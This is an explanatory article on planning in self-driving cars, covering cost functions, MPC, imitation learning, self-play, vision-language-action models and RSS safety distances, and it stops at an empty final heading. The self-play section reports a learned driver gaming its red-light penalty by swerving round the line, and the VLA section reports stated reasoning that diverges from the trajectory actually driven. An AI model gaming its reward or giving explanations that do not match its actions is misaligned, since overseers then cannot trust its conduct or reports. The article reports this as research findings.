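# Safety of self-driving cars' planning on open roads: junctions, roundabouts, overtaking and high speed

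## What a driving planner does, and what the open road adds

A self-driving car steers, accelerates and brakes with no person at the controls. Its planner is the software that chooses its path and speed for the next few seconds. The planner outputs a trajectory, which is a path with a time attached to each point, so it sets both position and speed. For example, a trajectory for passing a stopped bus might specify a curve round the bus and put the car level with the bus's rear bumper in four seconds.

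The planner is one part of an automated driving system (ADS). SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary of the field, defines an ADS as the hardware and software that together can perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis. Perception software turns sensor readings into a model of the surroundings, prediction estimates where other road users will go next, and control turns the planner's trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands.

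Planning on an empty road is mostly a geometry problem. Traffic makes it hard because the best move depends on what other people will do next, and some of them are waiting to see what the car does.

### One planning cycle

Before the cycle starts, the car needs a route. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how Autoware, an open-source driving system, uses a mission planner to find a route across a lane-level map and a motion planner to turn the next stretch of that route into a trajectory. The trajectory changes constantly during a trip, but the route rarely does.

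Take a car doing 10 metres per second (36 km/h) on a street with one lane each way. A bus has stopped 40 metres ahead, and an oncoming car is 150 metres away, also doing 10 metres per second.

Perception software first uses raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to build a model of the objects around the car and the free space between them. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) calls this an environment model. The map adds lanes, right-of-way rules and speed limits.

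The planner then predicts one or more possible futures for each road user. For example, the bus might have a 70% chance of staying put and a 30% chance of pulling away, while the oncoming car will almost certainly carry on.

The planner next needs candidate trajectories. Some planners generate hundreds and score them, while others produce one directly from a trained model. This example uses three: stop behind the bus, slow to 5 metres per second and decide later, or hold speed and go round. Going round means covering 40 metres to reach the bus, 12 metres to pass it and about 15 metres to get back in lane. Those 67 metres take 6.7 seconds. The oncoming car covers the same distance in that time, which would leave the two cars 16 metres apart and closing at 20 metres per second, 0.8 seconds from a head-on crash. The planner therefore rejects going round and slows down.

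Control software carries out the first part of the chosen plan. In Autoware, one controller keeps the car on the path and another keeps it at the planned speed. The cycle then repeats with new sensor data. If the bus driver has switched on an indicator in the meantime, the software predicts that the bus is more likely to pull away, which makes slowing down an even better choice.

The length of the plan matters a good deal in this example. Planners usually plan three to eight seconds ahead. A plan of only five seconds would end with the car alongside the bus and the oncoming car still 50 metres away, so it would contain no collision, because the danger comes later.

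Planners also update at different rates. *Beyond Planning* (2026), a paper on joining planning and control, uses 20 cycles a second, so all the processing in a cycle has to fit into 50 milliseconds. Perception takes about 16 of those. In *Not All History Helps* (2026), successive planning cycles are half a second apart. At 50 km/h a car travels 0.7 metres in the shorter interval and 7 metres in the longer one.

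A slow update cycle does less harm if something keeps correcting the car between updates. When *Beyond Planning* cut perception to five updates a second, the driving score collapsed for a car that held its last command until the next update, but barely changed for one that kept adjusting its commands.

A drawback of frequent replanning is that each plan can conflict with the last. *Not All History Helps* aligns the plans from three consecutive cycles of an earlier system and finds that their end points spread further apart each time. A car that starts to pull out, abandons the move and then starts again may well be worse off than one that had stuck to either decision.

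### Four ways to the same crash

People tend to say "the car made a bad decision" after any crash, but a bad decision is only one of the possible causes. Suppose a car is rolling up to a junction where it has to turn left across an oncoming lane. A motorcycle is coming the other way, 60 metres off at 15 metres per second, so it reaches the junction in 4 seconds. A turn begun now would have the car in the motorcycle's lane from second 3 to second 4.5. The right choice is to stop at the line. Instead the motorcycle hits the side of the car. Here are four histories that end there:

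- Perception puts the motorcycle at 90 metres instead of 60. On that figure it arrives after 6 seconds and the turn has 1.5 seconds to spare. The planner turns, correctly, on a wrong number.
- Perception gets the distance right, but the rider has forgotten to cancel an indicator, and prediction treats it as near certain that the motorcycle will leave the road before the junction.
- Distance and prediction are both right. The planner has everything it needs to see the overlap, but its scoring punishes waiting too heavily, and it turns anyway. This is the planning failure.
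- The planner chooses to stop at the line. The brakes deliver less than the command asked for, and the car rolls on into the lane.

*Beyond Planning* reports a test similar to the last case. Researchers added a constant steering error to a left turn at a junction at night and tested five controllers on it. With one, a standard feedback controller, the car collided about 6.3 seconds into the run.

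The other boundaries are less clear than the list suggests, especially in the second case. Drivers forget to indicate often enough that a good planner would not risk a crash by relying on indicators. *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* (2026), a survey of robot planning in general, argues for including the uncertainty of predictions in the planner's costs or constraints, so that the machine slows down or waits when it cannot tell what others will do. By that standard, a planner that treats an uncertain prediction as fact has also failed. Ullrich and colleagues go further and treat prediction as a central part of trajectory planning. Separating the faults still helps in fixing them, because better brakes will not correct a planner that penalises waiting too heavily.

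### What a closed track leaves out

On a closed track, engineers decide what the car encounters. The pedestrian is a dummy on a motorised platform, the other drivers follow instructions, and cones block a lane only if the team put them there.

Ullrich and colleagues point out that the goals and next decisions of other people on public roads are never certain. Those decisions also depend partly on what the car does. If the system predicts that an oncoming driver will brake once the car pulls out, it treats pulling out as safe and drives aggressively. If it predicts that nobody will ever adjust, the car becomes passive and can wait a very long time for a gap. Ullrich and colleagues describe both tendencies in existing planners and report growing efforts to let prediction and planning inform each other. A test in which the other driver is told to hold 50 km/h cannot show which tendency a planner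 has, because that driver does not react to the car.

Drivers also follow customs that no traffic code contains. A flash of the headlights means "after you" in some places and "I am not stopping" in others. Whether drivers take turns where a road narrows depends on the town.

Hidden areas are a different problem because the planner has to choose a speed that allows for someone who may not be there. If a child steps out from behind a parked van 12 metres ahead, a car doing 30 km/h can stop in about 9 metres, assuming half a second to react and firm braking (7 metres per second squared). At 50 km/h it needs about 21 metres. The speed limit may allow both speeds. Ullrich and colleagues make the same point with two scenes that contain similar amounts of free space, one on a motorway and one beside a school that has just let out. The car can use the space on the motorway, but beside the school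 children may be about to cross between the parked vehicles, and the permitted speed may be too high. They judge that human drivers are still better at combining such cues.

A planner can also move the car to see more, for instance by shifting over a little before it passes the van. The *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* survey recommends making better visibility one of a planner's objectives. A test track can include a van with a dummy behind it, but after a few runs the engineers who tune the planner know the dummy is there.

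Roads also change overnight, while maps lag behind. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter reports two incidents that preceded California's November 2026 order barring Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Three cars drove into an active road closure, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. Engineers can list roadworks in advance and recreate them on a test track, but they may not think to include a rolling police block until a car has encountered one.

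Suppose a team writes down 500 situations and runs each one 20 times without a failure. Those 10,000 successes are good evidence about the 500 situations. Suppose also that one junction crossing in 100,000 on public roads is unlike any of them. A fleet that makes two million crossings a day will meet 20 such cases daily. The team would learn nothing more about these cases by running the list another 20 times, though it would become surer of the original 500.

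Skill must carry over to new places to some extent, since no two real junctions are the same and the cars do get through them. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with California's utilities regulator, describes the company's technology as highly transferable to new environments. In the same letter, Waymo commits to a validation process before it drives without a human in any new area, which suggests that it does not rely on transfer alone. Tracks remain the right place to rehearse a near-collision at 100 km/h, but for the rest, developers use public roads. A California State Assembly paper puts the state's total at more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, nearly half of them driverless.

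### Where a system may drive, and who is responsible for watching

Developers design each self-driving system for a limited set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions, called its operational design domain (ODD). California's legal definition, which Waymo quotes in its letter, lists geographic area, road type, speed range and environmental conditions such as weather and daylight, and allows further limits.

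Waymo's ODD in that letter covers freeways, city streets, rural roads and car parks, at all speed limits and all hours, in rain and fog. It excludes driverless operation when snow or ice has built up widely on the road. If a car meets conditions outside its ODD, the system should perform a minimal risk manoeuvre to bring it to what the standards call a minimal risk condition, usually a safe stop.

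An ODD lists the conditions a system is designed for, but the same conditions can include very different situations, and planners may fail in only some of them. "City street, daytime, dry" describes both an empty avenue and the street outside a school. Including a condition in the ODD also doesn't prove that the system can handle it. Waymo's ODD included freeways when its cars drove into the closure.

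Driving automation systems also differ in who has to step in when they reach their limits. SAE International sorts them into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation with no restriction to an ODD), and three of these levels matter here.

| Level | Who drives while the feature is on | Who watches the road | Who acts when the system cannot go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | The system steers and controls speed under a human driver's supervision | The human | The human, at any moment |
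| 3, conditional automation | The system, within its ODD | The system | A human who must be ready to take over |
| 4, high automation | The system, within its ODD | The system | The system, which reaches a minimal risk condition by itself |

Level 2 is driver assistance, however capable it feels to the driver. According to The Robot Report, a robotics trade publication, SAE classes levels 0 to 2 as "driver support" and only levels 3 to 5 as "automated driving". Driverless operation, where nobody in the car has to be ready to drive, begins at level 4.

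The levels describe roles, not how well anyone performs them. SAE International gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on. That person is still the driver, though a negligent one. A level applies to the feature in use, so one car can offer several levels.

At level 2, an attentive human may catch the planner's mistakes. At level 3, the planner has to keep the car safe until the human takes over. If that takes ten seconds at 100 km/h, the car travels 278 metres in that time. A level 4 planner has no one to hand over to, so it needs a safe way to stop at every moment of the trip.

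In late 2026, Waymo offers driverless rides in 15 US metropolitan areas according to Potter, or 13 according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The rides use surface streets, and in five areas they also used freeways until Waymo suspended that service in November. Tesla carries passengers without a safety monitor in seven cities in Texas and Florida, according to *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (IT之家, 2026). *财报横评丨Robotaxi盈利拐点初现？* (刘, 2026) gives the worldwide robotaxi fleets of the Chinese companies Pony.ai and WeRide as 2,768 and more than 2,300. Both companies run mainly city taxi services, as does Baidu's Apollo Go. *小马智行* (虎嗅网, 2026) reports that Apollo Go operates in 30 cities, but does not separate out the cities where its service is driverless.

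## How planners choose a path and speed

A real planner needs a way to generate candidate trajectories, like the three that the car behind the stopped bus compared, and a way to rank them. In older designs, engineers write a cost function that assigns each trajectory a number, and the planner searches for the trajectory with the lowest. In newer designs, a model learns from recordings of human driving or from practice in simulation to produce good trajectories. Several companies now combine the two approaches.

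### Sampling candidates and scoring them

Planners that generate candidates usually measure position relative to the road. They use two numbers, called Frenet coordinates: s, the distance travelled along a reference line such as the centre of the lane, and d, the distance to the left or right of that line. A car that follows the line round a bend has d = 0 throughout, so even a winding road becomes a straight tunnel in these coordinates, as *Adaptive Sampling Control in Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicle* (2023) explains.

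*Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (2020) describes how to fill that tunnel with candidate trajectories. The planner samples speed profiles, such as stopping or holding speed, and pairs each with several sideways moves, such as shifting over slightly or changing lane. Ten speed profiles and seven sideways moves give 70 candidates. Sampling steering and acceleration values directly would be wasteful, because most of the results would not follow a lane.

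The planner in *Safe planning and control under uncertainty for self-driving* (2020) represents each sideways move as a fifth-degree polynomial, whose six coefficients are enough to match position, speed and acceleration at both ends. It compares the car's position along each candidate path with the predicted positions of other road users at the same moment. It discards any path that overlaps with them and scores the rest.

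Take a road with two lanes in each direction. The car is doing 10 metres per second, and a cyclist 30 metres ahead, near the right edge of the same lane, is doing 5. Suppose the cost function is:

cost = 2 × (speed lost, in m/s) + 1 × (sideways shift, in m) + 4 ÷ (smallest clearance, in m)

| Candidate | Speed lost | Sideways shift | Smallest clearance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down and follow | 5 | 0 | 17.5 | 10 + 0 + 0.2 = 10.2 |
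| Shift over and pass | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 + 1.5 + 4 = 5.5 |
| Change lane and pass | 0 | 3.5 | 3 | 0 + 3.5 + 1.3 = 4.8 |

The planner chooses the lane change because it has the lowest cost. If the clearance weight drops from 4 to 2, the costs become 10.1, 3.5 and 4.2, and the car squeezes past with a metre to spare. If the weight stays at 4 but another car is coming up fast in the left lane, the planner discards the lane change because it would cause a collision. Squeezing past then has the lowest cost of the remaining options. The self-driving car would wait behind the cyclist only if the clearance weight exceeded 9.

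A weight that gives sensible behaviour in one scene can give bad behaviour in the next. One remedy is to make some requirements fixed limits instead of weighing them against other goals. *A Review of Motion Planning for Highway Autonomous Driving* (Claussmann, Revilloud and colleagues, 2019) separates hard constraints, such as avoiding collisions and obeying driving rules, from soft ones, such as travel time and comfort. If 1.5 metres' clearance were a hard minimum, no choice of weights would let the car pass any closer.

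A planner can also search a grid instead of scoring whole trajectories. It divides the road into cells and finds the best-scoring way to reach each cell from the ones before it. It then does the same on a grid of distance and time to choose a speed. Choosing path and speed separately saves a lot of computation, but the planner may settle on a path for which traffic leaves no good speed.

These planners are the easiest to inspect, because an engineer can print the cost of every candidate and see which term determined the choice. They tend to fail because the weights are badly chosen or the sampling leaves gaps. If the only safe sideways shift is 0.8 metres and the planner tries only 0, 1.5 and 3.5 metres, the car brakes when it could have passed.

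### Model predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC) has no fixed list of candidates. A numerical solver adjusts a whole sequence of steering and acceleration commands until the cost stops falling. The car carries out the first command, and the solver starts again from the new position. A typical objective is to minimise

J = Σₖ [ w₁(dₖ − d\*)² + w₂(vₖ − v\*)² + w₃aₖ² ]

where k counts time steps, d\* and v\* are the desired offset and speed, a is acceleration and the w's are weights. The solution has to satisfy several constraints:

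- Each position and speed must follow from the previous ones according to a model of the vehicle.
- Acceleration and steering must stay within what the tyres, brakes and steering can deliver.
- The car must stay on the road.
- Its distance from every obstacle must be at least r at every step.

With 50 steps of 0.1 seconds and two commands per step, the solver has 100 numbers to choose.

Finding the best trajectory can be easy when there are no obstacles. *MMD-OPT* (2024) gives an objective with similar terms for smoothness, offset and speed, and a formula yields the best trajectory directly. The objective is a sum of squares and is shaped like a bowl, so it has a single lowest point and every downhill step leads towards it.

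Obstacles can split the set of safe trajectories into separate parts. Suppose a pallet lies in the middle of a one-way street. The car can pass safely with its centre 2 metres to the left or right of the pallet's centre, but the average of those two trajectories goes straight through the pallet. A set is convex if every point between two of its members also belongs to it, so the set of safe trajectories here is not convex. A solver that improves its first guess in small steps will usually stay on the side where it began, even if parked cars block that side further on.

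Averaging two safe crossing times can also produce an unsafe one. If another car will occupy a junction from second 4 to second 6, a self-driving car can safely cross at second 3 or second 7, but crossing at the average, second 5, would cause a crash.

One solution is to make the either-or decisions first. In *Jointly Learnable Behavior and Trajectory Planning for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019), a behavioural planner chooses which side to pass each obstacle on before the trajectory is fixed. Five obstacles with two sides each give 32 combinations, so a planner with 50 milliseconds to decide cannot always try them all.

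Model predictive control (MPC) produces smooth trajectories that respect the vehicle's physical limits, which is very useful at high speed. Engineers can see which constraint shaped a plan, but they have a harder time telling whether passing an obstacle on the other side would have been much better. Sometimes the constraints conflict and leave no solution, so the car needs a backup.

### Imitating human drivers

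Both methods require people to give every consideration a numerical weight, for example by deciding how many seconds of a passenger's time are worth half a metre of a cyclist's clearance. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, has said the company found "codifying human values" really difficult, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Imitation learning avoids setting these weights by copying people who already make such trade-offs.

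In behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, engineers record what a driver sees and does, then adjust a model until its outputs match the driver's actions as closely as possible on average across the recordings. However, the recordings contain only situations that the human driver got into. As *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) explains, a model that drives by itself makes small errors that lead to situations the human never demonstrated.

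If the model points the car one degree too far to the right at 10 metres per second, the car drifts 17 centimetres each second and is half a metre off its line after three seconds. Good drivers rarely drift like this, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. The model's next output is likely to be worse, which takes the car still further from the situations the model was trained on. This mismatch between training and driving is called covariate shift.

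*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that four leading models did much worse on ordinary turns at junctions when they drove the car than when they only planned its path. In an open-loop test, which scores a plan for a recorded scene without letting the plan move the car, the models produced successful plans for 86 to 95% of turns. When they drove by themselves in realistic simulators, they passed between 9 and 68% of turns, even though the rule for passing was more lenient. Traffic rarely caused the failures, since the car hit no other vehicle in nine out of ten of them.

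To find the cause, they took turns that a model normally passed and rotated the car by 4 degrees at the junction entry. This made a fifth to a third of the turns fail when the rotation was in the direction each model handled worse. Moving the car sideways by 5 centimetres made only 1 run in 176 fail. They also took failed turns and rotated each plan to cancel the car's heading error, which was typically less than 2 degrees. This fixed 36 of 71 turns, while rotations of the same size in random directions fixed three.

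The standard remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation). The model drives, a teacher labels what it should have done in the situations it reached, and the model trains on those labels too. Gao and colleagues started with an open-source lane-keeping model not designed for such turns. Training on recorded drives raised its pass rate from 19% to 51% in one simulator, and DAgger raised it to 76%. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) points out that the need for manual labels limits how far the method can scale, though in simulation another program can act as the teacher.

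An easier method is to push the car off its line on purpose and train the model on the recovery. Gao and colleagues also tried this, and their model recovered from 23 of 27 artificial errors, compared with 14 for a comparison model. But it got no better at the turns it drove by itself, apparently because the errors engineers inject differ from those the model makes.

### Copying the wrong cue

A model can also match the recordings by relying on the wrong cue. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) give the example of a camera view that includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model learns to brake when the light is on, and it does very well on the recordings. On the road, nothing prompts it to brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after someone has braked. A model that cannot see the dashboard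 has to learn to brake in response to the pedestrian, and it drives better.

Extra information can make a planner worse. de Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a realistic video game in which one model received the car's recent path and another did not. The model with the history predicted the recorded driver's actions better, but it had nearly twice as many collisions when it drove.

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a version called the inertia problem, in which a model given the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. In a 30-second wait at a red light, sampled ten times a second, "stay stopped" is correct for 299 of the 300 samples. A model can therefore disregard the light and be wrong only when the car should start moving. More recordings of the same kind do not help, and each version of the problem has so far needed its own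 fix or a resource-intensive remedy such as DAgger.

Planners that imitate human drivers are good at learning habits that nobody has written down, such as how far to pull over for an oncoming van in a narrow street. They are hard to inspect because they contain no explicit list of penalties for engineers to read. Engineers can change the input, for instance by hiding the dashboard, and see whether the output changes, but this works only for cues they have thought to test.

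### Self-play in simulation

Reinforcement learning trains a planner without recordings of human driving. A model acts in a simulator, a reward function scores the results, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. In self-play, the same model also controls the other road users, so the traffic becomes more skilled as the model improves.

The largest demonstration comes from Apple. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) introduces Gigaflow, a simulator that represents traffic as simple objects instead of camera images. One training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. At the paper's estimate of under $5 per million kilometres, the run cost less than $8,000.

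Each simulated world had up to 150 unscripted road users, which received rewards for reaching goals and penalties for collisions, running red lights and harsh acceleration. The weights on these rewards and penalties differed between road users, and none could see another's. Some drove cautiously and others ran red lights, and the model had to handle both.

The cars gained skills gradually. In one test, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes into one. After 100 million steps of experience, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After 5 billion steps, they could merge, but those in the far lane usually failed to. After 100 billion, they all got through reliably.

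The finished model beat specialist planners on three benchmarks without training on any human driving. In a separate simulation it averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compare this with roughly 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for American drivers. The comparison is weak because the other simulated road users ran the same model, with settings that put safety first, and the planner received their positions directly instead of working them out from sensors. The researchers say the method still needs to be validated outside simulation.

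A smaller attempt shows how the reward weighs progress against collisions. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained models on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Reaching a waypoint earned 0.25 points. A collision deducted C × (1 + 0.1v) points, where v is speed in metres per second and C is a random number between 0 and 1. At 10 metres per second, the most careful driver (C = 1) lost 2 points in a collision, equal to the reward for eight waypoints. A driver with C = 0.1 lost 0.2 points, less than the reward for one waypoint.

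Their simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction, with a penalty for crossing it. One model learned to swing into the oncoming lane and drive round the end of the line. This manoeuvre accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers reviewed. The reward also had no term for stop signs, and the model stopped at them only when another vehicle was approaching. Gigaflow's model rarely ran red lights under what seems to have been a very similar reward, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

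Even with a well-chosen reward, models trained by self-play, where every driver is a copy of the same model, can settle on a way of taking turns that no human would recognise. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) call such conventions "alien" in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. They add 30 minutes of human driving to the training and reward the model partly for staying close to it. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) also reports that self-play models often adapt too closely to their own behaviour.

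Self-play gives a planner far more practice with near-collisions than any recording of driving could, but researchers can only partly inspect how the resulting planner makes decisions. The Gigaflow team placed a simulated car at every point on a stretch of road and mapped the model's estimate of the danger at each. The map correctly showed fast cornering as risky, but it does not show why the model then chose a particular manoeuvre.

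### End-to-end and vision-language-action models

Gigaflow's planner worked from a structured list of objects. An end-to-end model instead takes in sensor data and produces a trajectory or driving commands, and training adjusts the whole system to improve that output. It can use details that a hand-designed list would leave out. For example, a list might record a pedestrian's position and speed but not that she is looking at her phone.

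A vision-language-action (VLA) model produces driving decisions in words as well as a trajectory. It usually builds on a network trained on large amounts of text and images, so it may recognise a burning vehicle or a police officer's hand signal even though these rarely appear in driving data. Recent examples include Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5, which Gao and colleagues tested, and the carmaker XPeng's *XCoT-VLA* (2026).

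Reasoning in words takes time because the model generates the text one piece, or token, at a time. If each token takes 20 milliseconds, a 60-token explanation takes 1.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 17 metres. XPeng's researchers replace the sentences with two to six special tokens that stand for driving-related reasons. The model can generate these in the time available for planning, but they give engineers less to read.

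A model's stated reasoning may also be a poor guide to what the car will do. A model can write "slow down for the pedestrian" and produce a trajectory at constant speed. *GRAVA* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reasoning of such models is often weakly tied both to the scene and to the resulting action. *Commit2Drive* (2026) trains the model to follow its stated decision. A fixed rule identifies the manoeuvre from the trajectory, so software can compare it with the stated decision, and training penalises a mismatch. This makes the explanation more useful, but a model can still state a bad decision and carry it out. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, argues that language should count as part of planning only if it leads to better trajectories.

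These models perform best in scenes that nobody anticipated, but their typical failures are hard to predict from their successes. For example, Alpamayo 1.5 passed 66% of turns in one of Gao and colleagues' simulators and 28% in another.

### A learned planner with a checker

A planner can use a learned model to propose trajectories and a separate layer to check them. Suppose the model proposes five, ranked from best to worst. The checker rejects the first because it passes too close to a cyclist and the second because it crosses a solid line. The third passes the checks, so the car follows it. If all five fail, the car needs a safe fallback.

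Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo says this layer also uses AI, so it does not rely purely on handwritten rules. Other designs use formal checks, which prove a trajectory safe under stated assumptions.

According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the planner in front of the checker combines three networks. A fast network combines camera, lidar and radar data, while a slower vision-language model looks for unusual situations. A third network uses both to predict traffic and generate trajectories. If a vehicle is on fire ahead and the lane beside it is clear, the fast network may detect only free space, but the slower one can signal that the car should turn round.

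A checker makes some failures much easier to find, because engineers can look up which rule rejected which trajectory. But if it relies on the same perception software as the planner, neither will detect an object that the software misses. A checker also cannot make a poor planner good. For the drifting turns in Gao and colleagues' tests, it could reject a trajectory that leaves the road, but the car would still need a better one. If the checker's limits are too strict, the car will keep stopping unnecessarily.

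### One model or separate modules

Companies disagree about how much of this structure a driving system needs. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) lists Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of end-to-end systems. Wayve argues that a single model adapts more easily to new cities, and its chief executive, Alex Kendall, wants to spread the cost of one general model over many uses. Wayve and Tesla also appeal to the "bitter lesson", the observation that simple methods with more data and computing power tend to beat carefully engineered ones.

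Companies also have a business reason to use end-to-end systems. In Yoshida's *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman notes that they need fewer people to label objects and write the code that joins modules together.

Waymo's main objection is that a company has to show its system is safe, which is hard when nobody can tell how the system reaches a decision. With separate parts, engineers can test whether the perception software found every pedestrian before they check how the planner responded. Pratik Agarwal, who directs onboard autonomy at General Motors, concedes in *Compound AI* (2026) that traditional modules adapt poorly to new places. GM trains the system end to end but keeps readable outputs in the middle and safety limits at the end. Agarwal thinks safety limits alone are not enough because they don't make the model easier to understand.

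In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) of Mobileye, which makes driving systems, doubt that more data will solve the problem. Many road scenes have several good responses, but a recording shows only one. This creates noise in training, and the noise from common scenes makes it hard to learn from rare ones. In their model, a situation ten times rarer needs a hundred times as much data. If error falls as slowly as it has in some language models, cutting it by a factor of 100 would take about 10²⁰ times as much data.

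That figure is best read as a warning against collecting data blindly, which developers do not have to do. The proof also concerns a very simple network. *Driving The Long Tail* (2026), by the same researchers, proposes software that identifies a type of failure, such as missing a fallen motorcyclist, and then finds or generates many examples for training. An end-to-end developer could do that too.

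Test results give the modular approach some support. Gao and colleagues cite a comparison on 28 kinds of traffic event in which a rule-based planner succeeded 81% of the time and the best of 20 learned planners 62%. Results from the road are harder to interpret. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, but they also have lidar, detailed maps and many years of development behind them. Tesla's end-to-end system has at least reached the stage of giving rides without a safety monitor.

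The two camps may differ less than their marketing suggests. Understanding AI notes that Waymo trains its networks together, end to end, and that Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system". Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo describes "end-to-end" as a way of training that works with one component or several. He favours a few large components and says the field has not agreed whether there should be only one.

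## Safe distances and guaranteed fallbacks

A checker that accepts or rejects trajectories needs a definition of "safe". Under the strictest definition, a trajectory is safe only if no crash can follow, whatever other road users do within the limits of physics. No car in traffic can meet this standard. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car on a motorway with other cars all round it. If one of them swerves into it, neither braking nor steering will prevent a crash.

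Every usable definition therefore assumes limits on what other road users will do. It might assume that the driver ahead brakes at no more than 8 metres per second squared, or that oncoming drivers stay on their own side. The car's safety envelope is the set of distances and speeds at which it can still avoid causing a crash under those assumptions.

### Time to collision

Time to collision is how long it would take two road users to collide if both kept their current motion. When one car follows another, it is the gap divided by the closing speed. A car that is 20 metres behind another and 5 metres per second faster has a time to collision of 4 seconds.

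Time to collision is a poor measure of danger when two cars are close together at equal speed. If both are travelling at 30 metres per second, 5 metres apart, the closing speed is zero, so the time to collision is infinite. But if the front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, and the rear car starts braking half a second later at 4 metres per second squared, they collide about 1.2 seconds after the front car began to brake. By contrast, a car travelling at 10 metres per second towards a stationary queue 30 metres away can stop in time with gentle braking, but its time to collision is only 3 seconds, so a planner that relied on this measure alone would rate this as more dangerous than the tailgating.

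It is still useful for scoring a test afterwards. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) records the lowest value in each simulated run to show how close the car came to hitting the vehicle ahead.

### The RSS following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the model that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed at Mobileye, allows for braking that has not happened yet. The rear car has to stay far enough back to stop even if the front car suddenly brakes hard. The minimum gap between the two bumpers is

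d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² ÷ 2b − v𝒻² ÷ 2B

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols are:

- vᵣ and v𝒻, the speeds of the rear and front cars
- ρ, the response time, which runs from the moment the front car brakes until the rear car does
- a, the most that the rear car may accelerate during the response time
- b, the least braking that the rear car will then apply
- B, the hardest braking expected of the front car

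The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term is the front car's own stopping distance, which the rear car can use as well. With ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the gaps are:

| | Both cars at 15 m/s | Both cars at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car, before braking | 7.8 m | 15.3 m |
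| Rear car, while braking | 32.0 m | 120.1 m |
| Front car's stopping distance | −14.1 m | −56.3 m |
| Minimum gap | 25.7 m | 79.1 m |

Doubling the speed triples the gap, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. The gap is equivalent to 1.7 seconds of travel at the lower speed and 2.6 seconds at the higher speed. A fixed two-second rule would give 30 metres at the lower speed, which is more than enough, and 60 metres at the higher speed, which is 19 metres too short.

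When the gap falls below the minimum, the car must make what RSS calls the proper response. It may accelerate at no more than a during the response time, and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. The proof that this works is by induction. A car that starts with a safe gap cannot hit anything while the gap stays safe. At the moment the gap becomes unsafe, the car still has just enough room for the proper response, which ends either with a safe gap or at a standstill. From there the same argument applies again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal study of RSS, works through this argument in a theorem prover and proves that cars following one another under these rules do not collide.

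In traffic, the car works out a separate limit on its acceleration for each nearby vehicle and obeys the strictest. RSS also defines a minimum sideways distance, and two cars are in danger only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways at once. If they are driving towards each other, both have to brake, and the one on the wrong side of the road has to brake harder. A car must also avoid an accident caused by someone else's mistake if it can do so without causing another.

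The formula compares only where the two cars stop. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) found that this misses some collisions when the rear car has the better brakes. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, and the front car brakes at 4 metres per second squared while the rear car can brake at 8. The rear car's stopping distance is so much shorter that the formula gives a minimum gap of zero. But the front car starts slowing half a second earlier, so if the gap is less than about 1.9 metres, the rear car hits it before their speeds are equal again. The original proof assumed that the rear car had the weaker brakes, so Koopman and colleagues add a term for the other case.

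RSS can work with any planner, including a learned one. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a switch that lets the planner drive while the gap is safe, gives control to a simple braking program when it is not, and returns control to the planner once there is room to spare. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* concludes that a car with such protection "will never cause an accident". Other drivers can still cause one by running into it.

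### Reachable sets and fail-safe trajectories

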